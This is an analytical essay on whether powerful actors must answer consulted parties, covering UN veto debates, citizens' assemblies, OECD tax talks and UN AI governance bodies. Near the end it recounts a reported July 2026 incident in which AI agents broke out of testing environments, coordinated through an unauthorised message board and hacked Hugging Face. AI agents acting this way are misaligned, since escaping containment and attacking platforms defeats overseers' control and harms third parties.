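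The second clause puts the vetoing state first on the list of speakers. The third invites the Council to send the Assembly a special report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate. The Council doesn't have to accept, but it did so from the start. It sent its first two reports six days before the debates of June and July 2022, and Arrocha Olabuenaga calls the first one "succinct". In April 2024 the US representative told the Assembly that the Council had submitted such reports consistently, whichever member had cast the veto, according to a United Nations press summary. The remaining clauses make "Use of the veto" a standing item on the agenda, so each veto can be discussed without anyone having to win a vote first.

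The resolution lets the vetoing state speak first in the debate but, as Security Council Report stresses, does not oblige it to explain itself. By March 2026, every permanent member that had cast a veto leading to one of these debates had chosen to speak. China did so again that October, and Russia in November. Speaking first is attractive because a state that declines leaves its critics to describe its motives.

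A more demanding proposal failed in 2012. Five small states, including Liechtenstein, proposed that a permanent member should explain any veto in writing and show that it was consistent with the Charter and international law. The permanent members opposed the draft, which also covered many other aspects of the Council's work. The UN's top lawyer advised that it would need a two-thirds majority, and the sponsors withdrew it. The 2022 resolution passed partly because it imposed no duty on the permanent members.

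### Why three permanent members supported it

Eighty-three states co-sponsored resolution 76/262, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which all hold a veto. Security Council Report suggests several reasons why these three would help to expose the veto's use. Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier and had vetoed the Council's response, so sponsoring the resolution was an indirect way to criticise Russia. France and Britain had not cast a veto since 1989, so they gave up little. France was also under pressure because the other 26 members of the European Union had all signed.

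The United States had more to lose, since it vetoes drafts more often than any permanent member except Russia. But many of its vetoes protect Israel, and the Assembly could already reopen its emergency special session on Israel and the Palestinians at any time. American diplomats could therefore expect criticism there whether or not the resolution passed.

These motives help explain how a consultative body can get powerful states to accept a reporting rule. Each of the three expected the rule to embarrass a rival more than itself. But because the rule covers every veto, it still applied when circumstances changed, and within two years the Assembly was using it to debate American vetoes on Gaza.

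### Sixteen debates and no resolution

United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, since updated) lists 20 occasions on which permanent members used the veto between the adoption of the resolution and 30 August 2026. The Assembly held 14 debates under the resolution and dealt with the other six occasions in emergency special sessions. It did not adopt a resolution in any of the 14 debates.

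Two more vetoes followed that autumn. On 17 September Russia and China blocked a US draft that would have kept a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran. Massoud's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports 11 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions. The Assembly debated the veto on 1 October. On 30 October Russia vetoed a US draft on Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco claims and mostly controls, and the Assembly opened its debate on 10 November. This brought the totals to 22 veto occasions and 16 Assembly debates by mid-November 2026.

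All 16 debates opened within ten working days. Few duties to respond in other institutions have been met so consistently, largely because the body required to hold these debates also wants them.

Attendance has been good too. Seventy-nine delegations, most of them represented by ambassadors, took part in the first debate, on North Korea, and North Korea also spoke. But the latest two debates, on Iran and Western Sahara, brought no immediate decision. The Iran debate ended with a plan to send the Council a summary (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). García's *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias* (2026) reports that the Assembly had taken no new decision on Western Sahara's status after the first day of debate. That debate was due to resume on 23 November (No te olvides del Sahara Occidental, *Sáhara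 Occidental*, 2026).

### Why veto counts cannot settle the question

Vetoes have become more frequent since April 2022, though we might expect fewer if the prospect of a debate deterred permanent members. Security Council Report counts 37 vetoed drafts from 2015 to 2024, with 20 in the first seven years and 17 in the last three.

| Period | Occasions | Per year | Leaving out Israel and the Palestinians | Per year |
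|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2021 | 20 | 2.9 | 18 | 2.6 |
| 26 April 2022 to mid-November 2026 | 22 | 4.8 | 12 | 2.6 |

The whole increase comes from one conflict. Ten of the 22 occasions since the resolution concern the war in Gaza or Palestinian membership of the UN, compared with two of the 20 before it. The rate on all other subjects has hardly changed. This is weak evidence against a deterrent effect, because the numbers are small and the subjects changed. Russia repeatedly vetoed drafts on Syria's civil war in the earlier period, but only two in the later one.

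There is also no comparison group, because the resolution has applied to all permanent members and all subjects since the same day. France and Britain had already stopped using the veto, so their behaviour cannot show whether the resolution had an effect.

The number of vetoes is also a weak measure because it depends on the sponsors of drafts as well as on the permanent members. Sponsors who know that a draft will fail can either drop it or force a vote. Since 2022, forcing a vote has also secured a debate in front of all 193 states, so the resolution may have produced some extra vetoes by giving sponsors another reason to put doomed drafts to a vote. A permanent member that wanted to avoid the debate could also warn sponsors privately that it would vote no. If they then dropped the draft, the count would fall even though the Council was just as paralysed.

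### Did any state change course after a debate?

In July 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have kept a border crossing into Syria open to UN aid for another twelve months. Within days the Council agreed on six months, the period Russia had wanted. Denmark told the Assembly that the "collective voice of conscience" of the Council's ten elected members might have helped bring about the deal. That may be true, but the Assembly did not debate the veto until 21 July, after the deal was done. A year later Russia vetoed another extension, and the Council's authorisation lapsed.

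China vetoed a draft resolution on North Korea in 2022 but abstained on another in 2024, while Russia vetoed both. But the 2022 draft would have tightened sanctions, while the 2024 draft would only have kept a panel of experts that monitored existing ones, so China may simply have objected to it less.

The most promising case comes from Gaza. The United States vetoed a ceasefire draft on 20 February 2024. When the Assembly debated this veto on 4 March, the Council's ten elected members delivered a joint statement there for the first time. Three weeks later they put forward their own text, demanding a ceasefire for the rest of Ramadan, and it passed because the United States abstained. The debate may have helped the ten to act as a group. But the American government was also under heavy pressure at home and from allies, and was increasingly at odds with Israel over the conduct of the war.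 It later vetoed ceasefire drafts in November 2024, June 2025 and September 2025. The debate was therefore at most one of several influences on a single vote.

### A public record, or a public ritual?

Defenders of the initiative mostly claim that it keeps discussion going after a veto, which is more modest than claiming that it deters vetoes. Speaking for a group of supporters in April 2024, Liechtenstein's representative said that the veto was "no longer the end of the conversation". Before 2022, a permanent member could block a draft in the fifteen-member Council and move on. Now it defends itself in the Assembly, before the states on whose behalf the Council acts under the Charter. Costa Rica's representative said in the first debate that the new procedure ended a "monologue" between the Council and the Assembly.

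The record can also clarify what other states meant by their votes. Latvia had voted for the American draft on Western Sahara, which described autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the only feasible solution. In the November debate, García reports, Latvia explained that its vote did not recognise Moroccan sovereignty or automatically endorse the autonomy plan. Diplomats can quote this statement if somebody later claims that Latvia supports either one.

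The Moroccan article *L'Assemblée générale de l'ONU se penche sur le veto russe* (Moutawakil, 2026) reported that the debate would not review the Council's decision. It described the mechanism's purpose as making a veto more damaging, politically and diplomatically, to the state that casts it, and eventually discouraging vetoes. The damage is to the state's reputation. Resolution 76/262 partly answers Stewart's doubts about reputation as a form of accountability by giving every member state a fixed occasion to appeal to it.

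Russia is the most persistent critic. Its representative told the Assembly in 2024 that the debates had not proved their added value and that some states used them to "pat themselves on the back". Russia also rejects the idea that a veto needs excusing. Anna Evstigneeva, the deputy head of its UN mission, said in October 2026 that the founders had created the veto to take account of the permanent members' positions and that others should stop presenting it as a defect (РАПСИ, *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон*, 2026). In an earlier debate, Russia argued that sponsors often put drafts that are bound to fail to a vote to make an opponent look bad.

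Russia has an obvious interest in this argument, but the point about sponsors is fair, since a debate rewards them for a failed vote. The debates also add less information than their supporters imply. Council members routinely explain their votes in the Council's public meetings, so the Assembly provides a larger audience for reasons that are mostly already known.

The format does little to test those reasons. The vetoing state speaks before it hears any criticism and has no duty to respond, and nobody rules on whether its explanation was adequate. In the Iran debate, China said it had voted no to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong". It blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and on American strikes against Iran during negotiations. That is an argument about who caused the crisis, but it does not explain why the UN would be better off without experts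 to monitor the sanctions. Individual states can question and judge the vetoing state in their speeches, but the Assembly as a body has done neither in these debates, so it has not acted as a forum in Bovens's sense.

Some critics would prefer a bolder reform. Brazil welcomed the initiative but said it left the main problem untouched, the lack of permanent seats for Africa and Latin America. South Africa warned that taking a deadlocked issue to the Assembly should break the impasse, not repeat the same divisions there. Voluntary alternatives have also won little support from the permanent members. Only France and Britain have joined a code of conduct under which 130 states promise not to vote against credible draft resolutions to stop mass atrocities.

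### Why the Ukraine session produced resolutions

Besides debating a veto, the Assembly can recommend measures to states in an emergency special session, as it has done before. These sessions date from 1950, when the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution while the Council was deadlocked over the Korean War. The resolution allows the Assembly to meet within 24 hours if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. A session can be called by a majority of the Assembly or by any nine votes in the Council, where the veto does not apply because the decision is procedural. Recommendations need the support of two-thirds of the states present and voting, and they are not binding.

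The Council referred Ukraine to the Assembly in February 2022, days after the full-scale invasion. When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on 30 September condemning its referendums in occupied regions, the Assembly reopened its session on Ukraine, and on 12 October it declared the referendums invalid. In November it recommended an international register of the damage Russia had caused. Six months later the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, set one up in The Hague.

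Just Security's *The U.N. General Assembly's Veto Initiative Turns One. Is it Working?* (2023) counted this as resolution 76/262's only success in the first three cases. That is generous, because the emergency session had been open since February and had already adopted a resolution deploring the invasion on 2 March, before the initiative existed. The new rule may have brought the October meeting forward, but the Assembly would very probably have held it anyway.

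The same article is more persuasive on why the debates about North Korea and Syria led nowhere. States criticised the veto and the countries that had used it, but none proposed anything for the Assembly to do. The Assembly could have recommended that states tighten their own sanctions on North Korea, as it once did for South Africa, or affirmed that purely humanitarian aid across Syria's border was lawful.

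The difference between emergency sessions and veto debates is political, according to Just Security. States treat an emergency session as a sign that the Council has handed over its responsibility, so they ask what they can usefully do, whereas they treat a veto debate as an occasion to complain. Legal powers do not explain the difference. Uniting for Peace was written for an Assembly that met for only part of the year and was not supposed to make recommendations on disputes before the Council. The Assembly now sits all year and routinely takes up matters that the Council is also considering. In 2016, while vetoes were blocking the Council, the Assembly created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria, and it did so outside any emergency session.

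A simpler explanation is that governments tend to reopen an emergency session when they already have a text and expect to win the vote. The Palestinian bid for UN membership supports this. The United States vetoed it on 18 April 2024. The Assembly opened its debate under resolution 76/262 on 1 May and adopted nothing. On 10 May the same states, now with a draft to vote on, met in the emergency session on Israel and the Palestinians and adopted a resolution giving Palestine additional rights in the Assembly. A count of resolutions adopted in the 16 debates would miss this one, even though it responded to the same veto.

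An Assembly resolution also needs somebody able to carry it out. The Council of Europe had the staff, the money and the will to run a register of damage. Palestine's new rights applied inside the Assembly, which could grant them directly. By contrast, the Assembly has repeatedly demanded a ceasefire in Gaza, but the warring parties were free to ignore these demands.

Western Sahara is a harder test. The Russian veto left the UN's peacekeeping mission there without a mandate after 35 years. Gaston (2026) argues in *Beyond the Veto* that the Assembly could use its own authority to continue the mission's work, such as monitoring the ceasefire line. But in the debate, states disagreed about the territory's future, with the United States defending Moroccan autonomy and Algeria, South Africa and others insisting on self-determination. Both sides might support a resolution limited to monitoring,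 if a government were willing to draft it and the Assembly were willing to fund the work.

### Vetoes that nobody has to cast

A permanent member can often get its way without triggering a debate. If it makes clear beforehand that it will vote no, the sponsors may weaken the draft or never submit it. Diplomats call this the hidden or pocket veto. In April 2023, for example, Myanmar's military killed more than 100 civilians in air strikes. Britain circulated a statement condemning the strikes, but the statement needed the agreement of every Council member and did not get it. Just Security presumes that Britain would have preferred a resolution but knew that one could not pass. Without a draft resolution or a vote, the Assembly had no veto to debate.

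When other Council members expect a veto and adjust in advance, the permanent members get their way without having to defend their objections in public. Such veto threats may well matter more than the vetoes on record. Security Council Report says that permanent members have used explicit or implied threats to prevent meaningful action on atrocities in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan, among other places.

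Nobody knows how often this happens, since sponsors usually circulate a draft as an official document only when they expect it to pass. Security Council Report proposes that a think tank or university regularly interview Council members and keep a record of veto threats. That would take a lot of work, and implied threats would still be hard to prove. Just Security suggests that sponsors put drafts to a vote even when they know the drafts will fail. This makes the veto visible, but the sponsors may lose the chance to pass a weaker text that the permanent member would have accepted.

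States can also defeat a draft without a veto by withholding support. On the day Russia vetoed the American draft on Western Sahara, the Council also voted on a Russian draft that would have extended the existing mission for a year. Three members voted in favour, the United States voted against, and 11 abstained. The American vote did not count as a veto because the draft was six votes short of the required nine (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). The two defeats together ended the mission, but only Russia's veto triggered a debate.

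A trigger that also included inaction, like the one in ICANN's section 18.6, would cover more of these cases. It might require a debate whenever the Security Council had failed to act on a serious crisis for a set time. But someone would have to decide what counts as a serious crisis, and the rule would lose the clarity that has made resolution 76/262 easy to apply.

### Recommendations that nobody has to answer

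In September 2025 the Assembly tried to make the debates more useful. Its Presidents had been writing informal summaries of them since the session that began in 2022. In resolution 79/327, the Assembly asked them to continue and to include "recommendations for action". Mexico and a group of 27 states that campaigns for better working methods in the Council were among those who pressed for this wording.

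One weakness of the early debates was that nobody proposed anything, and the change addresses this by giving one person the job of turning speeches into options. But the Assembly does not have to vote on the recommendations, and the Council, unlike the US Transportation Secretary, does not have to reply to them. The President also presides on behalf of all members, including the state that cast the veto, and so has reason to be cautious. Khalilur Rahman, who held the post in October 2026, opened the Iran debate by asking states not to assign blame. He also said the initiative could not substitute for effective action by the Council.

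Security Council Report discusses a more ambitious idea, a standing working group. After each veto, the group would consider whether the Assembly should adopt a resolution, help draft it and gather support. A UN official objected that this could add bureaucracy to work that enterprising governments already do themselves. The objection is persuasive for Ukraine and Palestine, which had determined sponsors, but less so for a crisis such as Mali's, where Russia ended UN sanctions with a veto in 2023 and the Assembly held one day of debate.

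Kenya has instead proposed a "constructive veto", under which a permanent member that blocked a draft would have to offer an alternative backed by at least one other permanent member or a majority of the elected ones. The Council would then have a second text to negotiate over, as ICANN's Board and governments did in their dispute over auctions. Russia and China could often back each other's alternatives, so the condition would constrain them less than it would a United States voting alone. Any binding version would need the consent of all five permanent members, because it would change the voting rule in the Charter.

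## Why do consultations with formal rights still end in tokenism?

The General Assembly's veto debates happen on time and in public, but they show little sign of changing what permanent members do. Many consultations with better rules also have little influence. The executive may act only on proposals it already liked, or ask for advice after it has decided. The people or states it consults may lack the staff and information to argue their case, or have no alternative if it ignores them.

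### Picking the proposals it already liked

Some of the best evidence on selective uptake comes from *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017), a study of 39 consultations that municipalities in the Spanish regions of Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid ran between 2007 and 2011. These included strategic plans, advisory councils and participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend part of the budget. The researchers sampled up to 20 proposals from each consultation. In 2014 they used documents, press reports and 162 interviews to find out what the municipality had done about each proposal, rather than what it had promised. They dropped 40 proposals on which key informants contradicted each other, which left 571.

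The municipalities had carried out 35 per cent of the proposals in full and about 31 per cent in part or with changes. They had rejected or never acted on about another 31 per cent. Most of these consultations were therefore not tokenism in the strict sense, but a proposal's chance of being carried out depended heavily on what officials already wanted. The table gives the estimated chance that a municipality would carry out a proposal in full, allowing for other differences between proposals.

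| Feature of the proposal | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| The governing party and the responsible officials fully supported it | 46% | 17% |
| It challenged existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |
| It came from participatory budgeting | 51% | 30% |

Expensive proposals were about 20 percentage points more likely to fail than cheap ones. A town's size, wealth and experience with consultation made no detectable difference. Font and colleagues conclude that municipalities would probably have carried out many of the successful proposals anyway.

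The effect of official support may be somewhat exaggerated. Researchers asked officials years later whether they had supported each proposal. By then the officials knew what had become of it, and people tend to remember having backed what they ended up doing. The overall success rate is probably overstated too, because the worst-run consultations left no records to study.

Participatory budgeting may do better because the municipality commits the money beforehand and residents often help oversee how it is spent. Both leave officials less room to pick and choose.

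### What happened to 149 proposals "without filter"

France tried to prevent selective uptake with a promise. After the Yellow Vest protests against a carbon tax, President Macron announced a Citizens' Convention on Climate. Its 150 members, drawn by lot, had to find socially just ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. They met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. About 130 experts advised them, and a team of lawyers helped turn their ideas into legal texts.

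Macron had promised to send the results of the Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter" to Parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly by regulation. *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (Pech and Pisani-Ferry, 2020) describes this promise as applying to the most fully developed proposals. But a president cannot make the French Parliament pass a law, and the prime minister had to explain this to the convention's members when they first met.

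The Convention produced 149 proposals. In June 2020 Macron accepted 146 of them (98 per cent) and rejected three: a tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways and a change to the preamble of the Constitution. Ministers then negotiated the details with parliamentarians, industry and other interested groups, and two independent counts put the Convention's success rate much lower.

| | Unchanged | Modified | Neither |
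|---|---|---|---|
| Courant, 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, counted what the government had accepted in its climate bill and in executive measures. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, looked at what France had implemented over a longer period. Both counts could be right. For example, the Convention proposed a tax on cars weighing more than 1,400 kg, which the government left out of the 2021 bill. But the government used the budget to introduce a tax on cars above 1,800 kg from 2022, and lowered the threshold to 1,600 kg in 2024. A researcher could reasonably have counted this proposal as rejected in 2021 and as modified later.

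A "modified" proposal can also retain very little of the original. The Convention proposed banning domestic flights on routes that a train could cover in four hours. Parliament set the limit at two and a half hours, and the ban covered three routes. When the Convention's members met again in February 2021, they gave the government 3 out of 10.

Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation, which is selective uptake like that in Spain. But they also found that detailed recommendations did better, and that some had not been part of the political debate before the Convention. This suggests the members had some real influence, because they raised ideas that the government could not have just been waiting to approve.

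Timing explains the Convention's losses better than a lack of expertise does, since few citizens' assemblies have had so much expert help. The members had finished their main work before the hardest bargaining began, while the ministries and lobbies could still take part. The members also could not vote on the bill or delay it.

### A council that stays to hear the answer

Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, has a system that addresses some of these problems. The region has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants and its own parliament, which created a permanent citizens' dialogue by law in 2019. A council of 24 citizens, each serving for 18 months, chooses subjects and convenes an assembly of 25 to 50 people, drawn by lot, to discuss each one. The first assemblies discussed care, inclusive schooling and housing.

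The assembly presents its recommendations to parliament in public. Parliamentarians and the responsible minister must then say whether and how they will carry out each one, and give reasons for any refusal. They meet the citizens again later to discuss progress, which the council tracks in the meantime.

In Ostbelgien, a permanent council sets the agenda for the citizens' assemblies. This matters because politicians who choose the subject can avoid awkward ones or wait until they have already made up their minds. The council also outlasts each assembly, and following up on proposals is part of its job from the start. In France, the assembly's members founded their own association, Les 150, to follow and defend their proposals, and the ecology ministry ran a public website that tracked the measures.

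There is less evidence that the system changes decisions. Christoph Niessen, Min Reuchamps and others have written about its origins and design, but nobody seems to have traced its recommendations one by one, as Font and colleagues did in Spain. Parliament can adopt only the proposals it likes if it explains why it refused the others, and no court or outside evaluator checks the explanation. The example is also hard to apply to states. Ostbelgien's parliament has only 25 members, who are likely to meet the participants again, and the region's citizens are not trying to restrain a government far more powerful than their own.

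### Consulted after the G7 had agreed

The inequality is much greater in international tax negotiations. For decades the main rules on taxing multinational companies came from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. In 2016 the OECD and the G20 opened this work to other countries through the Inclusive Framework, which now has 147 members. They take part "on an equal footing" and decide by consensus, so the poorer members formally have the right to object as well as to be heard.

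In October 2021, 136 members agreed to a deal with two parts. One would let countries tax a share of the profits of the largest multinationals with customers there, even if the companies had no offices there. The other set a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large multinationals. The seven rich democracies of the G7 had agreed on the outlines in June, including a minimum of "at least 15 per cent". The African Tax Administration Forum, an association of African tax authorities, wanted at least 20 per cent.

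The wider membership won some changes. The G7 had proposed reallocating at least 20 per cent of profits above a 10 per cent margin, and the final agreement set the share at 25 per cent. Small economies also got a lower sales threshold for claiming their share. But the treaty needed to reallocate these profits missed its 2024 deadline for signature, while dozens of countries went ahead with the minimum tax.

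The same thing happened when the United States wanted an exemption from the global minimum tax. Transport Topics reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent obtained the G7's agreement in June 2025 and in return persuaded Republicans in Congress to drop a proposed "revenge tax" from a bill. The Inclusive Framework approved the arrangement in January 2026. According to a US Treasury statement quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD finalizes deal on global minimum tax with US carveout*, companies headquartered in the United States would be subject only to American minimum taxes.

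The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* describes intense negotiations in the intervening months over a package that also simplified the rules, changed the treatment of tax incentives and provided for a later review of whether competition remained fair. Countries kept the first right to tax profits earned on their own territory, which matters particularly to developing countries. Milin and Georges (2026), in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, argue that the result is flawed but better than abandoning the tax. The other members could therefore still influence the terms, but by the time they formally decided, the G7 had already promised the United States its exemption.

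### One official for several committees

Developing countries also struggled to use the formal equality they had. Most of the detailed work takes place in expert groups called working parties, which are open to all members. Between 2015 and 2019, countries outside the OECD made up almost 75 per cent of the membership but less than 25 per cent of attendees. Excluding the G20's large emerging economies, the figures were 67 and 11 per cent. Of the remaining countries, only Nigeria had a place in the small groups that steer the working parties.

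The reasons were mostly practical. Meetings were in Paris, and many governments could not afford to send people to all of them. One or two officials often had to follow several committees on top of their normal jobs at home. One negotiator from an emerging economy sometimes read the papers on the plane, while larger countries had teams to prepare comments. An official with so little time to prepare can attend every meeting and still be unable to suggest a better text.

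Public claims of influence can hide this weakness. The OECD and the African Tax Administration Forum cited new guidance on pricing commodities, such as copper, as an early success for developing countries. But negotiators later gave most of the credit to large emerging economies, especially Argentina. Poorer countries joined the talks in January 2015, a month after the draft appeared, and the final version was even weaker than the draft.

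African officials did better once they pooled their expertise. From 2015 a committee of the Forum met before important sessions to agree on a common position, so the few people who could travel spoke for many countries. In 2018 a working party was about to adopt guidance on taxing companies' foreign branches. African governments feared the guidance would endorse a method that tends to move taxable profits from the country where a branch operates to the country where the company has its headquarters.

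The African delegates jointly withheld their consent until the text stated that the guidance did not extend this method to countries that had not adopted it. A smaller rich country had earlier raised the same objection alone and given up. The African delegates spoke late in the process, but they could hold up the guidance, and their demand was narrow enough to meet quickly.

Another group of developing countries, the G24, intervened much earlier in the talks on taxing digital companies by proposing its own system for deciding where these companies should pay tax. The OECD's staff used almost none of the technical design, but they added a simpler way to price some transactions, which developing countries had long wanted. They also began sending papers to the G24's negotiators in advance to find out what they would object to. The negotiators had no more votes than before, so they earned this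 anticipatory adjustment by being organised and well informed.

### When leaving changes nothing

Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could credibly leave. Few developing countries could make that threat in 2021. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka refused to join the October tax deal, and the others announced it without them. Staying out didn't protect a country from the minimum tax either, because if it taxed a multinational's profits at less than 15 per cent, other countries could collect the difference.

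In 2025, by contrast, the United States could refuse to apply the tax, and Congress could punish countries that applied it to American companies. Nigeria had the same right to object, but its refusal had much smaller consequences for the other members.

Hearson's *Imposing Standards* recounts that soon after the 2021 deal, the developing countries of the G77 proposed an intergovernmental tax body at the UN as an alternative. A brief for T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks that advises the G20, explains that they were dissatisfied partly because the Inclusive Framework's priorities often differed from those of poorer countries. Its rules could also be too demanding for these countries to administer or give them too little right to tax.

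Developing countries had enough votes to win at the UN. In December 2023 the General Assembly voted 111 to 46 to start work on a tax convention, with most rich countries opposed. A year later it approved the terms of the negotiations by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, but many other rich countries stayed.

The United Nations (2026) plans nine negotiating sessions over three years and expects final texts in 2027. The fifth, in August 2026, was the first at which governments worked on concrete drafts of all three agreements: the convention, a protocol on taxing cross-border services and another on tax disputes. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) calls the session an important procedural gain for African governments but not a breakthrough on substance. In *Africa Fights for a Fair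 Share of Global Tax*, Fabricius (2026) reported in September that fundamental differences remained.

These differences resurfaced in Nairobi, where the sixth session began at the end of November. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), which the campaign group updates during the talks, describes disputes over single words. Zambia, speaking for the African Group, wanted the draft to say that states should "adopt" measures on harmful tax practices rather than "explore" them. Mexico, Switzerland and several EU countries opposed the change. Norway, Britain and Germany argued that an existing convention already allowed tax authorities to help each other. Kenya replied that existing standards should meet those of the new convention, not the other way round. Pakistan proposed requiring states to act promptly on requests for help and give reasons for refusing them, which would give governments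 a duty to respond to each other.

The negotiators also disagree about who should control the convention. *The UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation Negotiations* (2026), from the South African research institute SAIIA, recommends that the convention's members vote by majority when they cannot reach consensus. Ireland, speaking for the EU's 27 members, asked for broad-based consensus, optional protocols and respect for existing agreements. The EU's position would protect states from new obligations they had not accepted, but it could also reproduce the deadlocks that developing countries went to the UN to escape.

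A majority can adopt a treaty, but it cannot make the countries where most multinationals are based ratify it. The UN talks have given developing countries control over the agenda and a draft that others must argue against, but not yet much leverage in the older forum at the OECD, where members approved the American exemption while the UN negotiations were under way. An alternative will strengthen developing countries' position there only if rich countries come to believe that it could work without them or that staying out would hurt them.

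### When limited influence is fair

It may be proper to limit the influence of the people consulted when they neither pay for a decision nor answer for it. A Spanish mayor who accepts a proposal for a new sports hall must find the money and answer to all the town's voters, including those who missed the meeting. Rejecting expensive proposals more often than cheap ones may therefore be prudent. Font and colleagues accept that a municipality can have sound reasons to refuse or change proposals, and say that explaining those decisions publicly then becomes crucial.

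Similarly, in France, voters could not remove the 150 members of the Convention, so Parliament had good reason to keep the final decision on laws that would bind everyone. But Macron was still wrong to promise the members a power he could not give them. An honest mandate would have stated from the start that Parliament could reject their proposals and that the government would have to explain each of its own refusals.

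The argument is much weaker in international tax. A bad rule costs developing countries revenue, and the 2021 deal also required its members to give up their own taxes on digital services. Finance ministers in developing countries have to fill the gap in the budget. The United States can fairly say that Congress never agreed to the global minimum tax and that other states should not impose it on American companies. But that objection concerns what the United States should have to accept, and it doesn't entitle the G7 to settle the terms for everyone else.

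Bearing some of a tax rule's costs strengthens a state's case for being consulted before the powerful members commit themselves, and for having the experts it needs to take part paid for. It doesn't entitle the state to a veto, because almost every state could then block almost any tax rule. A reasoned reply may be enough for residents who want a sports hall at other people's expense, but a government that stands to lose revenue needs a chance to change the rule before it takes effect.

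## What can consulted states require of today's AI bodies?

Developing countries took their dispute over tax to the United Nations because they had the votes to win there. On artificial intelligence, the UN has a forum open to every state and a scientific panel to inform it. Three smaller arrangements also coordinate AI policy: a G7 process, a network of government testing institutes and a new organisation led by China. The resolution that founded the two UN bodies does not oblige any government or company to respond to what states say there. Public descriptions of the other three mention no such duty either.

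### From a speech in Geneva to a summary

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly UN meeting of up to two days, at which governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss how to govern AI. The UN General Assembly established both the Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution limits both bodies to non-military matters, so states cannot use them to question how armed forces use AI.

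The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page counts delegations from 163 countries, a share of the world's states that few consultations exceed. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds that over 60 ministers came.

States that wanted to speak in the thematic sessions had to sign up beforehand. According to a United Nations transcript, the points they raised would go forward "for consideration in the Co-Chairs' summary". The President of the General Assembly appoints the two co-chairs, one ambassador from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs don't have to include any particular point or explain why they left one out, and nobody has to respond to their summary.

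The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia published their 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging: AI's promise needs to be weighed against its risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment; human rights, especially children's, need protection at every stage of an AI system's life; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

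Few governments would object to any of this, which makes it hard to follow up. The summary's call for investment, at least as the UN Innovation Network reports it, doesn't specify who should invest, how much or by when, so no one can show that anyone has refused. The governments that advise ICANN had the same trouble tracking their vaguer advice.

The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, gives states a little more influence. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". Because the governments have to agree, one that objects can hold out for different wording, which is more than it could do in Geneva. But the text will only feed into further discussions and a later review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. *Connecting the IISP-AI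 to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, points out that the first co-chairs still found differing views on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". While governments disagree about institutions, the easiest text for them to agree on is one that leaves institutions out.

The resolution's verbs show how little it demands. It uses "requires" only for candidates for the Scientific Panel, who must disclose conflicts of interest and commit to doing the work. It merely "encourages" UN agencies to consider the contributions of the Panel and the Dialogue, and only in their work on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire skills and equipment. ICANN's Board has much stronger duties towards governments.

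### Scientists who may not prescribe

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. IT-Online reports that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and that the co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The Secretary-General recommends the members and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any country or institution. States can therefore decide who sits on the Panel, but not what happens to its findings.

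The Panel must produce one report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can report that a safeguard doesn't work, but it is not supposed to tell anyone to adopt a better one. This helps keep it out of political fights, and the UN's climate panel works under a similar rule. But it also means a government or company has no recommendation to accept or refuse. The Panel has no investigators of its own, since its task is to analyse existing research.

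States can question the Panel when its co-chairs brief the Assembly "up to twice a year", with no minimum set. The purpose of these briefings is to "hear views". The co-chairs can explain their evidence, but they do not control the companies or governments whose conduct states are likely to ask about.

One of the Panel's first thematic briefs described how, in July 2026, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts this as background to that September's UN meetings. A government reading the brief would want to know what OpenAI had changed since July. But the brief, unlike an NTSB recommendation, set no deadline for OpenAI or the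 American government to answer. Either may choose to explain itself, but the other UN members cannot use the Panel to require it.

### Friends and guests of the G7

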